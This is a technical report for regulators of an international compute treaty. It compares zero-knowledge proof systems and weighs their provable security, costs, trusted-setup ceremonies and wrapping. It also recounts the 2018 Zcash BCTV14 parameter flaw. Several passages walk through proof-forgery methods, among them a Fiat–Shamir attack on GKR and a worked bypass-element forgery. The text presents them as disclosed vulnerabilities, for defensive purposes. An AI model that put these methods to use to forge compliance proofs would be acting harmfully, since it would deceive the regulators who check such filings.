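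In *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*, the Ethereum Foundation (2026) announced better.codes, a public contest in which anyone can set AI agents to work on one such problem. The proof checker Lean verifies every entry. One contestant bounded the number of nearby codewords for a structured code of length 2¹⁸ and rate 1/2, out to a distance of 76,790 positions. That is only about ten positions past the code's Johnson bound of about 76,780, but Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed–Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, call it the first meaningful step past the bound for a specific set of points.

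They generalised the method with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier algorithms searched for one equation that every nearby polynomial must satisfy. In the new algorithm, that equation can also include the polynomial's derivatives. The decoder is not given their values, but it can still use them because a polynomial that passes through a known point must satisfy a fixed relation with its derivatives there. For sufficiently low constant rates over prime fields, the algorithm finds all polynomials near a given list of values, at distances almost up to capacity, for any choice of evaluation points.

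*Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes* (September 2026) extends capacity results to ordinary Reed–Solomon codes and to mutual correlated agreement. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (October 2026) proves correlated agreement for any fixed distance short of capacity if the field's characteristic, the smallest number of 1s that sum to zero, is at least the degree bound k. A field built on a 31-bit prime meets this condition for the fleet's table of 2²² rows, but binary fields, where 1 + 1 = 0, do not. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) reports that other researchers have ruled out a general bound of the desired kind on one common type of binary domain.

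These theorems do not revive the old conjecture. They also bound the number of lucky values by a power of n, but the exponent depends on how close one goes to capacity. For the fleet's table and field, an exponent of six would give a bound of 2¹⁴⁴ lucky values, which guarantees nothing because there are only 2¹²⁴ possible values. *Affine Combiners* describes a bound of order n²/q slightly beyond the Johnson range, where q is the size of the field, but stays within that range itself to prove small, explicit errors over every finite field. Justifying 50 queries at rate 1/4 would require much smaller exponents or a much larger field.

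### What deployed systems claim

In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation wrote that deployed systems target 128-bit security, but that the full guarantee holds only if the conjectures are true. A system documented as having "128 bits" of security may therefore have a considerably lower proven level. Contestants are still trying to raise the proven level of koalaIRS12, the benchmark on better.codes, to 128 bits. The benchmark comes from *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026).

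The foundation has also set deadlines for zkEVMs, the systems that prove the execution of Ethereum transactions. According to TodayOnChain, developers were to enter their systems' settings in a common security calculator, soundcalc, by February 2026, reach 100 bits of provable security by May, and 128 by the end of the year with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* describes the 100-bit stage as a quiet retreat from an earlier demand for 128 bits at first deployment.

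Blockchains have a strong reason to rely on conjectures, because they pay for every byte of a proof. A regulator that receives one proof per operator per quarter doesn't have that reason, so it can avoid the dispute over the conjectures by demanding 128 queries at rate 1/4 under the Johnson bound and choosing a field large enough for the folding errors. It should write "128 provable bits" into the agreement and attach the theorem and calculation, since "128-bit security" can describe a system with half as many queries.

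### The Fiat–Shamir transform

Bulletproofs, Halo 2 and STARKs all use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces each of the regulator's random questions with a hash of everything sent so far. The operator cannot choose a convenient question, because any change to its earlier messages changes the hash.

The hash has to cover everything the operator could vary, including the statement. If software leaves out the commitment to the total, for example, the operator can compute the questions first and then choose a commitment that fits its answers. Bünz and colleagues added a warning about this to their own paper after the security firm Trail of Bits reported vulnerabilities in 2022, and recommend using an established library. OtterSec's *Unfaithful claims* reports similar breaks in six zkVMs (systems that prove the execution of ordinary programs) and identifies values that the prover supplies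 to the verifier's equations as the usual source of such bugs.

The security of even a correct implementation depends on the random oracle model. In that model, FRI and several systems built on it provably keep nearly all their security under Fiat–Shamir. But a real hash function is a fixed program, which a circuit can run. *On the (In)security of Kilian-Based SNARGs* (Bartusek, Bronfman and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of gap to construct hash-based proofs that fail under Fiat–Shamir, though the constructions need either a contrived hash function or a contrived proof component.

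In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov removed that reassurance in *How to Prove False Statements*. They attacked a standard protocol based on GKR, a method that checks a circuit layer by layer, starting from its outputs. In outline, the attack works as follows:

1. The operator commits to the circuit's private inputs, and the hash of that commitment determines a random number r.
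2. The regulator tests whether all the outputs are zero by checking a random combination of them. With two outputs, it checks whether (1 − r)y₁ + r·y₂ = 0.
3. The operator's circuit contains a copy of the commitment procedure and the hash function, so it can compute r from its own inputs.
4. The circuit outputs y₁ = r and y₂ = r − 1. The two can never both be zero, yet the combination is always zero and the regulator accepts.

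The researchers extended the attack to any computation. Given an honest circuit and a desired false result, they could build a second circuit and an accepted proof that it produced that result. The second circuit gives the same output as the first on every input, so testing would never reveal a difference.

Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found the result exciting as theory but saw no route to practical attacks, since it only extends a known problem to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived) situations". That judgement is fair when honest developers write the circuits. It is less reassuring for a compute treaty, where a state-backed operator may offer to write the compliance circuit and has a strong motive to contrive one that allows such an attack.

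Neither side should therefore supply the circuit alone. Each should compile it from agreed source code, as with PLONK and Groth16 keys. Compiling would not expose a trick in the source itself, so reviewers should also look for any part of the circuit that computes the proof system's own hash. They cannot ban that hash outright, because a circuit that checks another proof, as in wrapping, legitimately has to contain it. Choosing the hash function only after the circuit is final makes the attack harder, but Khovratovich and colleagues also describe versions that would still work, though these need a very deep circuit or further assumptions.

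The attack applies to non-interactive GKR systems whose circuits are deep enough to compute the hash. It does not affect Groth16, which uses the SRS instead of Fiat–Shamir to make its proof a single message. Nobody has published an equivalent attack on Bulletproofs, Halo 2, PLONK or FRI-based STARKs, although all of them use Fiat–Shamir and could in principle have a similar weakness. Some newer STARKs include GKR as a component, so a regulator has to check whether a given STARK uses it.

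An operator and a regulator who know each other can run the proof as a live exchange, which blockchains cannot do. The regulator's questions are then unpredictable, so no circuit can compute them in advance, and a forger gets one attempt instead of billions. Both sides should contribute to the randomness, because the secrecy proof for interactive Bulletproofs assumes that the regulator picks its questions honestly. Courts and other states cannot rely on a transcript of this exchange, so they would have to help generate the randomness or ask for a separate Fiat–Shamir proof.

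### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could recover a KZG or Groth16 trapdoor from the public string, even if the ceremony was honest. It could also find the x that relates the base points of a Bulletproof, and whoever ran it could then open commitments to any value. Cryptographers expect hash-based STARKs to remain secure with suitable settings, because the best known quantum attacks on hash functions only speed up searching. The threat does not look immediate. In April 2026, Project Eleven (2026) awarded a prize for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key, the largest public demonstration up to then, while deployed curves use keys of about 256 bits. But a compute treaty may run for decades, and Bünz and colleagues point out that someone can make a Pedersen commitment now and open it falsely once such computers exist. Publishing the extra point rG alongside each commitment would bind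 the operator permanently, but a quantum computer could then uncover the readings. Without that point the readings stay hidden permanently, so the parties have to decide whether the regulator's evidence or the operator's secrecy should last longer.

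## What each system costs when a regulator checks the proofs

Transparent systems remove the trapdoor, but their proofs are larger or take longer to check. This is a serious drawback on a blockchain, but it matters less to a regulator that may receive only a few hundred proofs a year.

### Measurements

Two projects published measurements in 2026 comparing several systems on the same task. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) tests Bulletproofs, a KZG version of Halo 2, and a STARK library called Winterfell by proving that an encrypted number lies in a permitted range. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares 15 systems on one type of Apple M1 computer. One of its tests proves the SHA-256 hash of a message of up to 2,048 bytes, which takes roughly a million equations in Groth16. Another proves that an ECDSA signature is valid.

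The table labels these as the range, hash and signature tests. The Groth16 proving time comes from *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026), which tested small circuits with compliance rules such as a valid signature and a threshold.

| | Groth16 | PLONK-type with KZG | Bulletproofs | STARKs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof size | 128–256 bytes | Range: 2.0 KB. Hash: 15.8 KB | Range: 0.9 KB | Range: 18.8 KB. Hash: 72–218 KB |
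| Checking time | Three pairings, for any circuit | Range: 9.7 ms. Hash: 33 ms | Range: 1.2 ms, growing with the circuit | Range: 1.1 ms. Hash: 1.5–12.5 ms |
| Proving time and memory | Compliance circuits: 1.1–1.4 s | Signature: 1.14 s. Hash: 584 MB | Range: 2.2 ms | Signature: 0.35 s. Hash: 35.6 s and 11.1 GB |
| Parameters the operator stores | Hash: 592 MB | Hash: 16.5 MB | Base points, which it can derive | Hash: 25.5 KB |
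| New ceremony | For every new circuit | Only if a circuit outgrows the string | Never | Never |
| Soundness depends on | Pairings and a ceremony in two phases | Pairings, a hash function and one ceremony | Discrete logarithms and a hash function | A hash function |

Figures are comparable only within the same test, and even those comparisons are imperfect. The range-test sizes include an encrypted number and a signature as well as the proof, and Winterfell ran at about 100 bits of conjectured security. The STARK figures for the hash test come from several programs. Of these, Miden has the fastest check but also the 35.6-second proving time.

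Published sizes for Groth16 proofs range from 128 bytes to about 1 KB, although every proof consists of three elliptic-curve points. Together the points have eight 32-byte coordinates, or 256 bytes. Compression halves that. The larger figures probably come from writing the coordinates as decimal text, which roughly triples the size.

Differences in software can outweigh differences between proof systems. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports about 1.5 seconds to check a Bulletproof for a circuit of only 73 equations, more than a thousand times as long as in the range test. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (Nainwal, Kamble and Awathare, 2025) reports 1,807 milliseconds to check a Groth16 proof and 472 milliseconds to check a STARK. The two proofs were for different statements, one cubic equation for Groth16 and a sequence of 1,023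 numbers for the STARK, and both programs were simple study implementations. The proof the paper calls Groth16 also has eight elements, like a Pinocchio proof, while a Groth16 proof has three.

*A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* (Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak, 2026) avoided this problem by making every system prove the same public claim. No type of system was best on every measure. Groth16's advantage was its small proofs, which stayed under a kilobyte, but Winterfell's proofs were the fastest to check on an ordinary computer.

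### A year of filings

On Ethereum, the sender pays for every byte and every checking step. *Proof Types*, from Succinct, the company behind the SP1 proof system, puts a Groth16 proof at about 260 bytes and 270,000 gas, Ethereum's unit for pricing computation. Ethereum's software also rejects ordinary transactions with more than 128 KB of data, so the 218 KB STARK that RISC Zero's software produces would not fit in one.

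If 100 operators each file one proof a quarter, the regulator receives 400 proofs a year. Peigné and colleagues estimate that the combined STARK in their training-verification scheme would be about 200 KB, close to the measured size for RISC Zero, their reference software. At that size, a year's proofs would take up 80 MB. RISC Zero takes 12.5 milliseconds to verify a proof, so at that speed one computer could check all 400 in five seconds.

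Stronger security would raise these figures without changing the conclusion. At rate 1/4, moving from about 100 bits of conjectured security to 128 bits of provable security takes roughly two and a half times as many queries. A 200 KB proof would grow to about 500 KB, and the year's filings to 200 MB.

Groth16 would reduce the 80 MB to about 51 KB, but the regulator would have to help run a ceremony or examine someone else's. RISC Zero's *Trusted Setup Security* tells users to allow 32 GB of memory for checking the transcript of RISC Zero's own ceremony. That check takes far more computing than a year of STARK checks, and the regulator would still have to decide whether it trusts any of the contributors.

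Bulletproofs take longer to check. At the speed implied by the 2019 measurements of PLONK, summing about 67 million curve points for the fleet of 10,000 accelerators would take about two and a half minutes per filing, or 17 hours a year. An agency could manage this too, although the extra time would be noticeable if it required weekly reports.

Proving takes much more computation than checking, and the operator pays for it. Proving the fleet's 10,000 signatures would take a desktop computer about one to just over three hours, at 0.35 to 1.14 seconds each. The real figure could be higher. *Benchmarks Report* warns that combining circuits adds time and memory that separate tests do not capture. Groth16 also needs large proving keys, about 12 GB for the fleet's 20 million equations if key size grows in proportion to the circuit. A company with 10,000 accelerators can afford this once a quarter.

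### When small proofs matter

Proof size becomes a problem only when reports are very frequent. If the same 100 operators filed every hour, the regulator would receive 175 GB of STARKs a year and could check them all in about three hours. If every one of their million chips filed its own proof every day, the regulator would receive 73 TB a year, which Groth16 would cut to 47 GB. But an operator could avoid most of that volume by combining its chips' reports into one proof before filing.

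Low-powered inspection devices are a better reason to use small proofs. The documentation for *sp1-verifier 6.4.0*, SP1's checking software, recommends that constrained devices include only the Groth16 and PLONK checkers, not the STARK checker. A 128-byte proof also fits in a printed QR code, so it could leave an isolated facility on paper. An inspector who can wait for the result could instead take the STARK back to an ordinary computer.

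Some uses require checking proofs inside other proofs. For example, a treaty body might want to show that 100 confidential totals add up to less than a global limit, using a circuit that checks 100 operators' proofs. The number of equations each check adds to the circuit then matters more than the proof's size in bytes. Succinct says its compressed STARKs take little computation to check inside SP1, and RISC Zero's software can also merge several STARKs into one. Neither system needs Groth16 for this.

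### How wrapping brings the ceremony back

RISC Zero's software and SP1 are zkVMs, so the operator can write the compliance rule as an ordinary program, in a language such as Rust, instead of designing a circuit. Turning a run of that program into a wrapped proof takes six steps:

1. A compiler translates the program into instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. The operator runs the program on its readings, and the software splits the run into segments. In SP1, each covers about four million instructions.
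3. The software makes a STARK for every segment.
4. It makes further STARKs proving that it checked the earlier ones, until a single STARK covers the whole run. RISC Zero's software merges them in pairs, and SP1 in batches of three or four.
5. SP1 proves this last STARK again over a field that suits elliptic-curve systems, as *Crate sp1_prover* describes.
6. A Groth16 or PLONK circuit checks the final STARK, and the operator files the proof that the check succeeded.

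The regulator receives only the proof from the sixth step, which shows that the operator had a valid STARK. Anyone who holds the wrapper's trapdoor can produce that proof without a STARK. The system's soundness therefore depends on a ceremony, even if its documentation calls the inner STARK transparent. RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* lists the integrity of the Groth16 ceremony among its assumptions.

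Most contributors to these ceremonies came from the blockchain industry. L2BEAT, a site that assesses blockchain projects, describes them in *RISC Zero*, *SP1 Hypercube* and *SP1*, which covers an older version.

| Wrapper | Shared powers-of-tau string | Second phase for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero, Groth16 | Polygon zkEVM, 55 participants | 238 participants, publicly announced |
| Older SP1, Groth16 | Aztec Ignition, 176 participants | 7 contributors to the SP1 project, no public call |
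| SP1 Hypercube 6.1.0, Groth16 | Perpetual Powers of Tau, first 54 contributions | 18 participants |
| SP1, PLONK | Aztec Ignition, 176 participants | Not needed |

The 18 participants in SP1 Hypercube's trusted setup came from Succinct, Coinbase, Polygon, OP Labs, Offchain Labs, Alpen Labs, Etherealize and Across Protocol. All eight are blockchain organisations, and several use or build proof systems. A government that distrusts the whole industry would therefore have no participant it trusts.

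The Polygon string that RISC Zero used appears to contain the same 54 contributions as SP1's string, plus a final random value. If so, the two Groth16 wrappers are not independent safeguards, because those 54 contributors could together forge proofs for both, even if every second-phase contributor was honest.

Succinct's PLONK option needs no new ceremony because it reuses Aztec Ignition, but anyone who knew that ceremony's trapdoor could forge proofs. Succinct's *Proof Types* mentions the reuse, yet describes the option as needing no trusted setup. A regulator therefore can't rely on how a product's documentation describes the setup and has to find out which reference string the product loads.

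RISC Zero can upgrade its permitted inner circuits without another ceremony because its wrapper takes a fingerprint of them, called the control root, as a public input. SP1's Groth16 wrapper has gone through several ceremonies. The original had 7 participants, the one for an earlier release of Hypercube had 12 by L2BEAT's count, and the current one has 18.

Treaty members could keep the existing software and run their own setup ceremony with new contributors. Citrea, a Bitcoin project that wraps RISC Zero's STARKs in Groth16, did this for its wrapper. Any member that distrusted the 54 people behind the existing first-phase string would also contribute to the first phase.

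### Whether the STARK hides the readings

Dropping the Groth16 wrapper solves the regulator's problem but may create a privacy problem for the operator. The wrapper hides its private inputs, which include the STARK, so the regulator can't see any information the STARK leaks about the readings. Without the wrapper, the regulator receives the STARK itself, along with any information it leaks.

SP1's STARKs did not provide zero knowledge as of March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) used SP1 to prove that its researchers had an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic curves, without publishing the circuit. The paper states that individual STARK proofs in SP1 "do not currently satisfy the Zero Knowledge Property", so it used the Groth16 wrapper to provide that property. Succinct's page compares its proof types by size and cost, and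 does not promise secrecy for the unwrapped ones. An operator should treat unwrapped proofs as succinct but not zero-knowledge.

It is less clear whether RISC Zero's proofs are zero-knowledge. In July 2024, after Ulrich Haböck and Al Kindi examined the secrecy of STARKs, RISC Zero (2024) warned that several implementations, including its own, could not provably claim zero knowledge, though it knew of no attack. Its *Cryptographic Security Model* describes perfect zero knowledge as a target but says the company has not written a mathematical proof of it, and urges caution where privacy is critical. Proofs of single segments also reveal how long the program ran, but merging them removes this leak.

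The weakness is a wider one. *Benchmarks Report* found that 7 of its 15 systems did not hide the witness at all.

How much an unmasked STARK would reveal depends on what the regulator already knows. Each value that the operator opens is a weighted sum of all the entries in one column of the execution trace, with weights that anyone can calculate. A hundred opened values therefore give the regulator a hundred equations, which is too few to recover 10,000 unknown readings. But a regulator that already knew all but a hundred entries in the column, perhaps from an inspection, could generally solve for the rest. A regulator could also test a guess about the entire column.

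To keep both protections, the operator could wrap the zkVM's STARK in a second transparent proof that, unlike the STARK, hides its witness. Only the second proof would leave the operator's site, so the STARK would not need to be zero-knowledge. Alternatively, the operator could file the Groth16 proof and keep the STARK on site, where an inspector would check it on an isolated machine. An honest operator could then show the STARK without handing it over, while one who had used the trapdoor to forge the filing would have no valid STARK to show.

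### Conditions for accepting unwrapped proofs

Even without the wrapper, a regulator has to trust the rest of the software, which can have flaws unrelated to a ceremony. L2BEAT records two such flaws that RISC Zero fixed in 2025. One involved the division of signed integers. The other let a malicious host, the computer that runs the prover, write to any location in the program's memory, and in a compute regime the operator controls the host. SP1 also had two such flaws that year, both in the Plonky3 library that its STARKs used.

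A regulator that accepts only unwrapped proofs should therefore set these conditions:

1. **One merged proof per filing.** Separate segment proofs take up more space and can reveal how long the program ran.
2. **A written proof of zero knowledge for the exact version and settings in use.** The operator should also make the proofs on its own machines, because whoever runs the prover can see the readings.
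3. **128 provable bits of security in every layer.** RISC Zero rates its weakest layer at 96 bits, and that figure depends on a conjecture. L2BEAT reports 98 proven bits for SP1 Hypercube, so neither meets this condition yet.
4. **Fixed fingerprints for the compliance program and for the circuits that merge proofs.** Code4rena's *Succinct Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) found that SP1's Groth16 and PLONK checkers accepted proofs with an untrusted fingerprint for the merging step. A similar gap in a STARK checker could let an operator substitute a merging program that skips the checks.
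5. **A build that both sides can reproduce.** As with a circuit, compiling from agreed source exposes a substitution, but not a compiler error, which would affect both builds. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines that risk and notes that real projects have to compile with optimisations switched on to keep proving affordable. Testing the compiled program, or comparing results from two different compilers, would give some protection.
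6. **A checker that rejects every other kind of proof.** Besides wrapped proofs, these include the "fake receipts" that RISC Zero provides for developers' prototypes, which contain no proof at all.
7. **Stored readings**, for new proofs of old totals if a flaw like those of 2025 comes to light.

These conditions rule out most current software. Only two of the 15 systems in *Benchmarks Report*, ProveKit and Ligetron, combined zero knowledge, soundness against quantum computers and 128-bit security, and a regulator would still have to confirm that the 128 bits are provable. Their proofs are large by blockchain standards, at up to 614 KB for ProveKit and 12.2 MB for Ligetron. The 400 filings would take up about 5 GB a year if each were as big as Ligetron's largest proof. Checking them would take 44 minutes at Ligetron's slowest measured speed of 6.59 seconds per proof.

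## The Zcash parameter flaw found in 2018

A ceremony can leave a system open to forgery even if every contributor is honest and destroys its share. Zcash launched in 2016 with a variant of the Pinocchio proof system, and its parameters came from a ceremony with six contributors. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company that developed Zcash, realised that the published setup procedure revealed values that should have stayed hidden. Anyone who had those values could counterfeit the currency without knowing the trapdoor. The company shipped a fix on 28 October 2018 and disclosed the flaw on 5 February 2019.

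### Six contributors and one program

The ceremony took place in October 2016. In Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, its chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, named five of the six contributors: himself, the computer scientist Andrew Miller, Peter Van Valkenburgh of the research group Coin Center, Derek Hinch of the security firm NCC Group, and Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had been sceptical of the plan. The sixth took part as "John Dobbertin". Locke (2022), in *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man*, reported that this was Snowden, the National Security Agency whistleblower.

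Each contributor bought a new computer, removed its wireless hardware before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. Messages reached it on write-once DVDs, so investigators could later see everything it had received. The team linked the hashes of all messages into a chain and time-stamped it in the Bitcoin blockchain. NCC Group also tried to steal a share from a spare copy of its machine to see how hard that would be.

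*A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (Bowe, Gabizon and Green, 2017) sets out the mathematics. Each contributor drew eight secret numbers and used them, over four rounds, to transform the points received from the previous contributor. Every message went into a transcript that anyone could check afterwards. The paper gives a proof that someone controlling five of the six contributors still could not forge zk-SNARK proofs.

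Todd later argued that the contributions were less independent than they looked. All six contributors had started their machines from the same DVD. Todd wrote in *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing* that the DVD was built on a ready-made Linux system of hundreds of megabytes, which nobody could realistically inspect. The build also used a compiler released the day before, and the build script asked for the latest stable version instead of a specific one, so reviewers could not easily reproduce the DVD. A hidden defect in this software could have made all six shares predictable. Todd identified no such defect, but the contributors could not rule one out.

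The contributors also followed the same instructions, which did contain a defect. Wilcox had warned in 2016 that destroying the secret would not make counterfeiting impossible, because Zcash might have an unrelated flaw. NCC Group's *Zcash Cryptography and Code Review* (2016) found 15 issues, none of them critical, by comparing the software with its specification and with an earlier design. Such a review can catch code that departs from the design, but this flaw was in the design itself.

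### A missing proof and an earlier flaw

The Pinocchio variant, BCTV14, named after its designers Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza and the year 2014, made proofs faster to check. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger et al., 2024) explains that the designers gave no security proof for it and relied on Pinocchio's because the two systems were so similar.

Parno (2015) had already warned about this family of systems in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*. The note examined a change that the same four researchers had made to Pinocchio, which Parno had helped to design. A Pinocchio verifier computes the public inputs' contribution to three sets of polynomials. In the changed version, the verifier computed only one of the three and left the others to the prover, which saved the verifier two point multiplications per public value. A technical report justified the change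 with an unproved lemma, which was false.

The lemma required the public inputs' polynomials to differ from one another. Parno showed that they must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In Parno's example, a small circuit multiplies two public inputs, b and c, and the verifier's calculation depends on them only through 3b + 4c. A prover first proves honestly that 2 × 10 = 20, where 3b + 4c is 46. The prover then changes the inputs to 10 and 4, which also give 46, so the verifier accepts the old proof as evidence that 10 × 4 = 20.

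Parno confirmed the attack on libsnark, the designers' own software, after switching off one optimisation. With the optimisation on, libsnark accepted a different false statement. Its developers patched it by adding equations to make the polynomials independent.

Parno's note also shows the original and modified setup procedures side by side. The modified one includes the extra elements that Gabizon recognised as dangerous three years later. Parno's attack did not require them, and the patch addressed only the dependence between polynomials. A full security proof would have had to account for every element in the modified procedure.

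### How the extra elements worked

A BCTV14 proof has eight elements, and the flaw concerns two of them, A and A′. A encodes the operator's private values. The regulator multiplies each public input by a point from the verification key and adds the results to A. The tests of the circuit's equations use only this sum.

A dishonest operator might try to cancel the value the regulator added by putting a public-input term into A. The second element, A′, prevents this. It must equal α times A, where α is one of the setup's secrets. The operator does not know α, so it can build A′ only from points the setup has already multiplied by α. Pinocchio publishes these points only for private values, so the operator could not compute the A′ that matches an A containing a public-input term.

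BCTV14's setup procedure also published the α-multiples for the public inputs. Honest operators and regulators never used them. *CVE-2019-7167 Detail* (2019), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), calls them "bypass elements".

Suppose there is one public input, with arithmetic modulo 101 and each point written as its hidden number. The input's element is 9 and α is 4, so the leaked element is 36. An honest proof for the input 50 has A = 20 and A′ = 80. To change the input to 10, the forger has to make up for the 40 that has gone missing:

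1. Add 40 × 9 = 360 to A. This gives 380, which wraps to 77.
2. Add 40 × 36 = 1,440 to A′. This gives 1,520, which wraps to 5.

| | Honest proof | Altered proof |
|---|---|---|
| Public input | 50 | 10 |
| Input × 9 | 450, which wraps to 46 | 90 |
| A | 20 | 77 |
| A′ | 80 | 5 |
| A × 4 | 80, equal to A′ | 308, which wraps to 5, equal to A′ |
| Input × 9 + A | 66 | 167, which wraps to 66 |

The remaining tests have the same results as before because the sum is still 66. The other six elements of the proof do not change. *The infinite inflation glitch*, a post on the research group Vac's forum, gives the full derivation. With several public inputs, the forger adds one correction for each input.

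The forger never learns that α is 4. Without the leaked 36, the forger could not complete the second step. Although the verification key contains points that hide 9 and 4, a pairing can test their product but cannot output it as a point for use in A′.

*On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) also contains the missing security proof. The proof holds in an idealised model if the setup omits the extra elements and the circuit's polynomials meet an algebraic condition.

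### One honest filing and many false ones

Suppose the fleet of 10,000 accelerators has a limit of 10²⁵ operations per quarter, and performs 8 × 10²⁴ in the first quarter and 1.5 × 10²⁵ in the second. Under a setup like BCTV14's, the operator could file honestly for the first quarter. For the second, it could make another proof from its first-quarter readings, replace the period and the commitment, which are both public inputs, and adjust A and A′ to match.

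The circuit requires each counter's signature to cover the stated period. The altered filing passes anyway, because the sum that the regulator checks still encodes the first quarter's inputs. The operator could change the limit in the same way. If the law exempted fleets below 10²⁴ operations from inspection, the operator could turn a proof of a total under 10²⁵ into a proof of a total under 10²⁴.

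An operator that had never complied could alter the proof in a competitor's filing. A regulator that compared filings might notice, since six of the proof's eight elements would match. It would not notice an operator reusing its own readings from a quarter when it did comply, because the operator can make a new proof from those readings, with fresh random numbers, before each alteration.

Opening the commitment would expose the lie, because the readings behind C would either add up to more than T or lack valid signatures. But a court would order the opening only if something else had aroused suspicion.

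The operator's secrecy would have survived. Bowe and colleagues proved this for the Zcash parameters, and Wilcox said the flaw had exposed no private data. Design and coding errors tend to hurt the verifying side. Chaliasos and colleagues studied 141 reported vulnerabilities in compact proof systems, of which 124 broke soundness and three broke zero knowledge. The study excluded weaknesses in setup ceremonies, and many of the reported flaws had no working exploit.

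### Kept secrets, wrong instructions and skipped steps

*Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues) describes the party that generates the parameters as trusted to correctly run the algorithm specified by the proof system. This description assumes that the algorithm itself is correct. "Trusted setup risk" covers three failures, which need different defences.

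| Failure | Example | Who can forge | Does one honest contributor prevent it? | How a regulator can find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody keeps or reassembles the trapdoor | The collusion that Zcash's ceremony guarded against | Whoever holds the trapdoor | Yes | It cannot |
| Everyone follows a faulty procedure | BCTV14 | Anyone with the leaked elements | No | By checking the security proof against everything the setup publishes |
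| Somebody leaves out a step | The skipped second phase at Veil Cash and FoomCash | Anyone with the public key | Only if the contribution takes place and reaches the deployed key | By comparing the key with the transcript |

Zcash used air gaps, DVDs and secret identities to guard against someone keeping the trapdoor. A seventh honest contributor would have reduced that risk further, but would also have followed the procedure and output a new set of the same dangerous elements. The parameters would still have passed the well-formedness check, because each extra element had exactly the value that the procedure prescribed.

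A public transcript let outsiders verify the ceremony. Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) explains that this transcript contained the elements, so anyone with a copy could create false proofs.

A regulator should therefore ask for a security proof that assumes the attacker knows the whole transcript, including intermediate values. A security proof for the proof system alone, or for a similar system, is not enough. *Snarky Ceremonies* analyzes Groth16 and its ceremony jointly in this way. Reviewers can also check who needs each published element. According to *The infinite inflation glitch*, some implementations of BCTV14 were immune to the flaw because they left out the unused elements.

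Faulty procedures and skipped steps can also undermine transparent systems. The flaw Parno found, for example, came from a missing check in the verifier and did not depend on anyone's secret.

### From discovery to disclosure

Gabizon found the error while preparing a conference talk about the ceremony protocol. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency*, reports that only four people at the company knew about it before the fix: Gabizon, Sean Bowe, Wilcox and Wilcox's brother Nathan. They feared that an announcement would cause panic and invite attacks on every currency that used BCTV14.

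They hid the repair inside Sapling, an upgrade that replaced BCTV14 with Groth16. Wilcox had said in 2016 that the company intended to change its proof system, so the switch did not reveal a problem. Groth16 needed new parameters, and Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* says nearly 200 people contributed to the new ceremony or helped develop, coordinate or review it.

The company also took the old transcript offline and kept a backup. *The infinite inflation glitch* calls the deletion accidental in one passage, but elsewhere credits the company with acting quickly to stop further downloads. Deliberate removal is more plausible, since a forger needed the transcript. While the transcript was offline, newcomers could not verify the ceremony themselves.

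On 13 November 2018, 16 days after the fix, the company warned two other affected projects, Komodo and Horizen, that BCTV14 was flawed. It recommended Groth16 but withheld the details of the flaw. It had chosen these two partly because they had the highest market values after Zcash among the affected projects. Horizen completed its upgrade by 18 January 2019.

Smaller projects got no warning. One of them, Bitcoin Private, had a market value of $18 million and was apparently still vulnerable when the flaw became public. Bowe told Hackett that there was "no way for us to responsibly disclose" the problem to its team, which was then facing allegations that somebody in the project had secretly created coins. Wilcox said the company had not wanted to tell more people until most of the money at risk was safe.

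Neha Narula, who directed a digital currency research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Hackett that anyone who knows of such a flaw can exploit it fairly easily and anonymously. This is a good reason to tell few people, but the four who knew could have exploited it too. The ceremony had been designed so that users needed only one of six contributors to be honest, but for 241 days they unknowingly relied on all four of these insiders being honest.

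### Whether anyone used it

Wilcox believed nobody had exploited the flaw. Very few people understood the cryptography well enough to find it, and the company had seen no unusually large transfers. *The infinite inflation glitch* adds that hardly anyone had accessed the transcript before its removal, and the flaw had gone undetected for about four years.

These reasons suggest that counterfeiting was unlikely, but they do not rule it out. A forger needed only one copy of the transcript, and a careful one would have avoided large transfers. Altered proofs passed every test, and Zcash hid the amounts that might have exposed them. The company conceded that it could not be certain. *The infinite inflation glitch* states at one point that counterfeiting did not happen, which the evidence does not establish. Public accounting limited any damage because nobody could withdraw more coins from the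 old hidden pool than its recorded balance, as participants in the forum thread *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* pointed out.

These arguments would be much less reassuring to a compute regulator. A state that wanted to cheat could employ the few people with the necessary expertise. Taking the transcript offline would achieve little, because every diligent party would already have downloaded it to check the ceremony, and the regulator would have no transfers to monitor.

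Unlike Zcash, a regulator could ask for new proofs of the old totals under a sound system to find out which filings to investigate, rather than estimate how likely cheating was.

### If a regulator or an operator had found it

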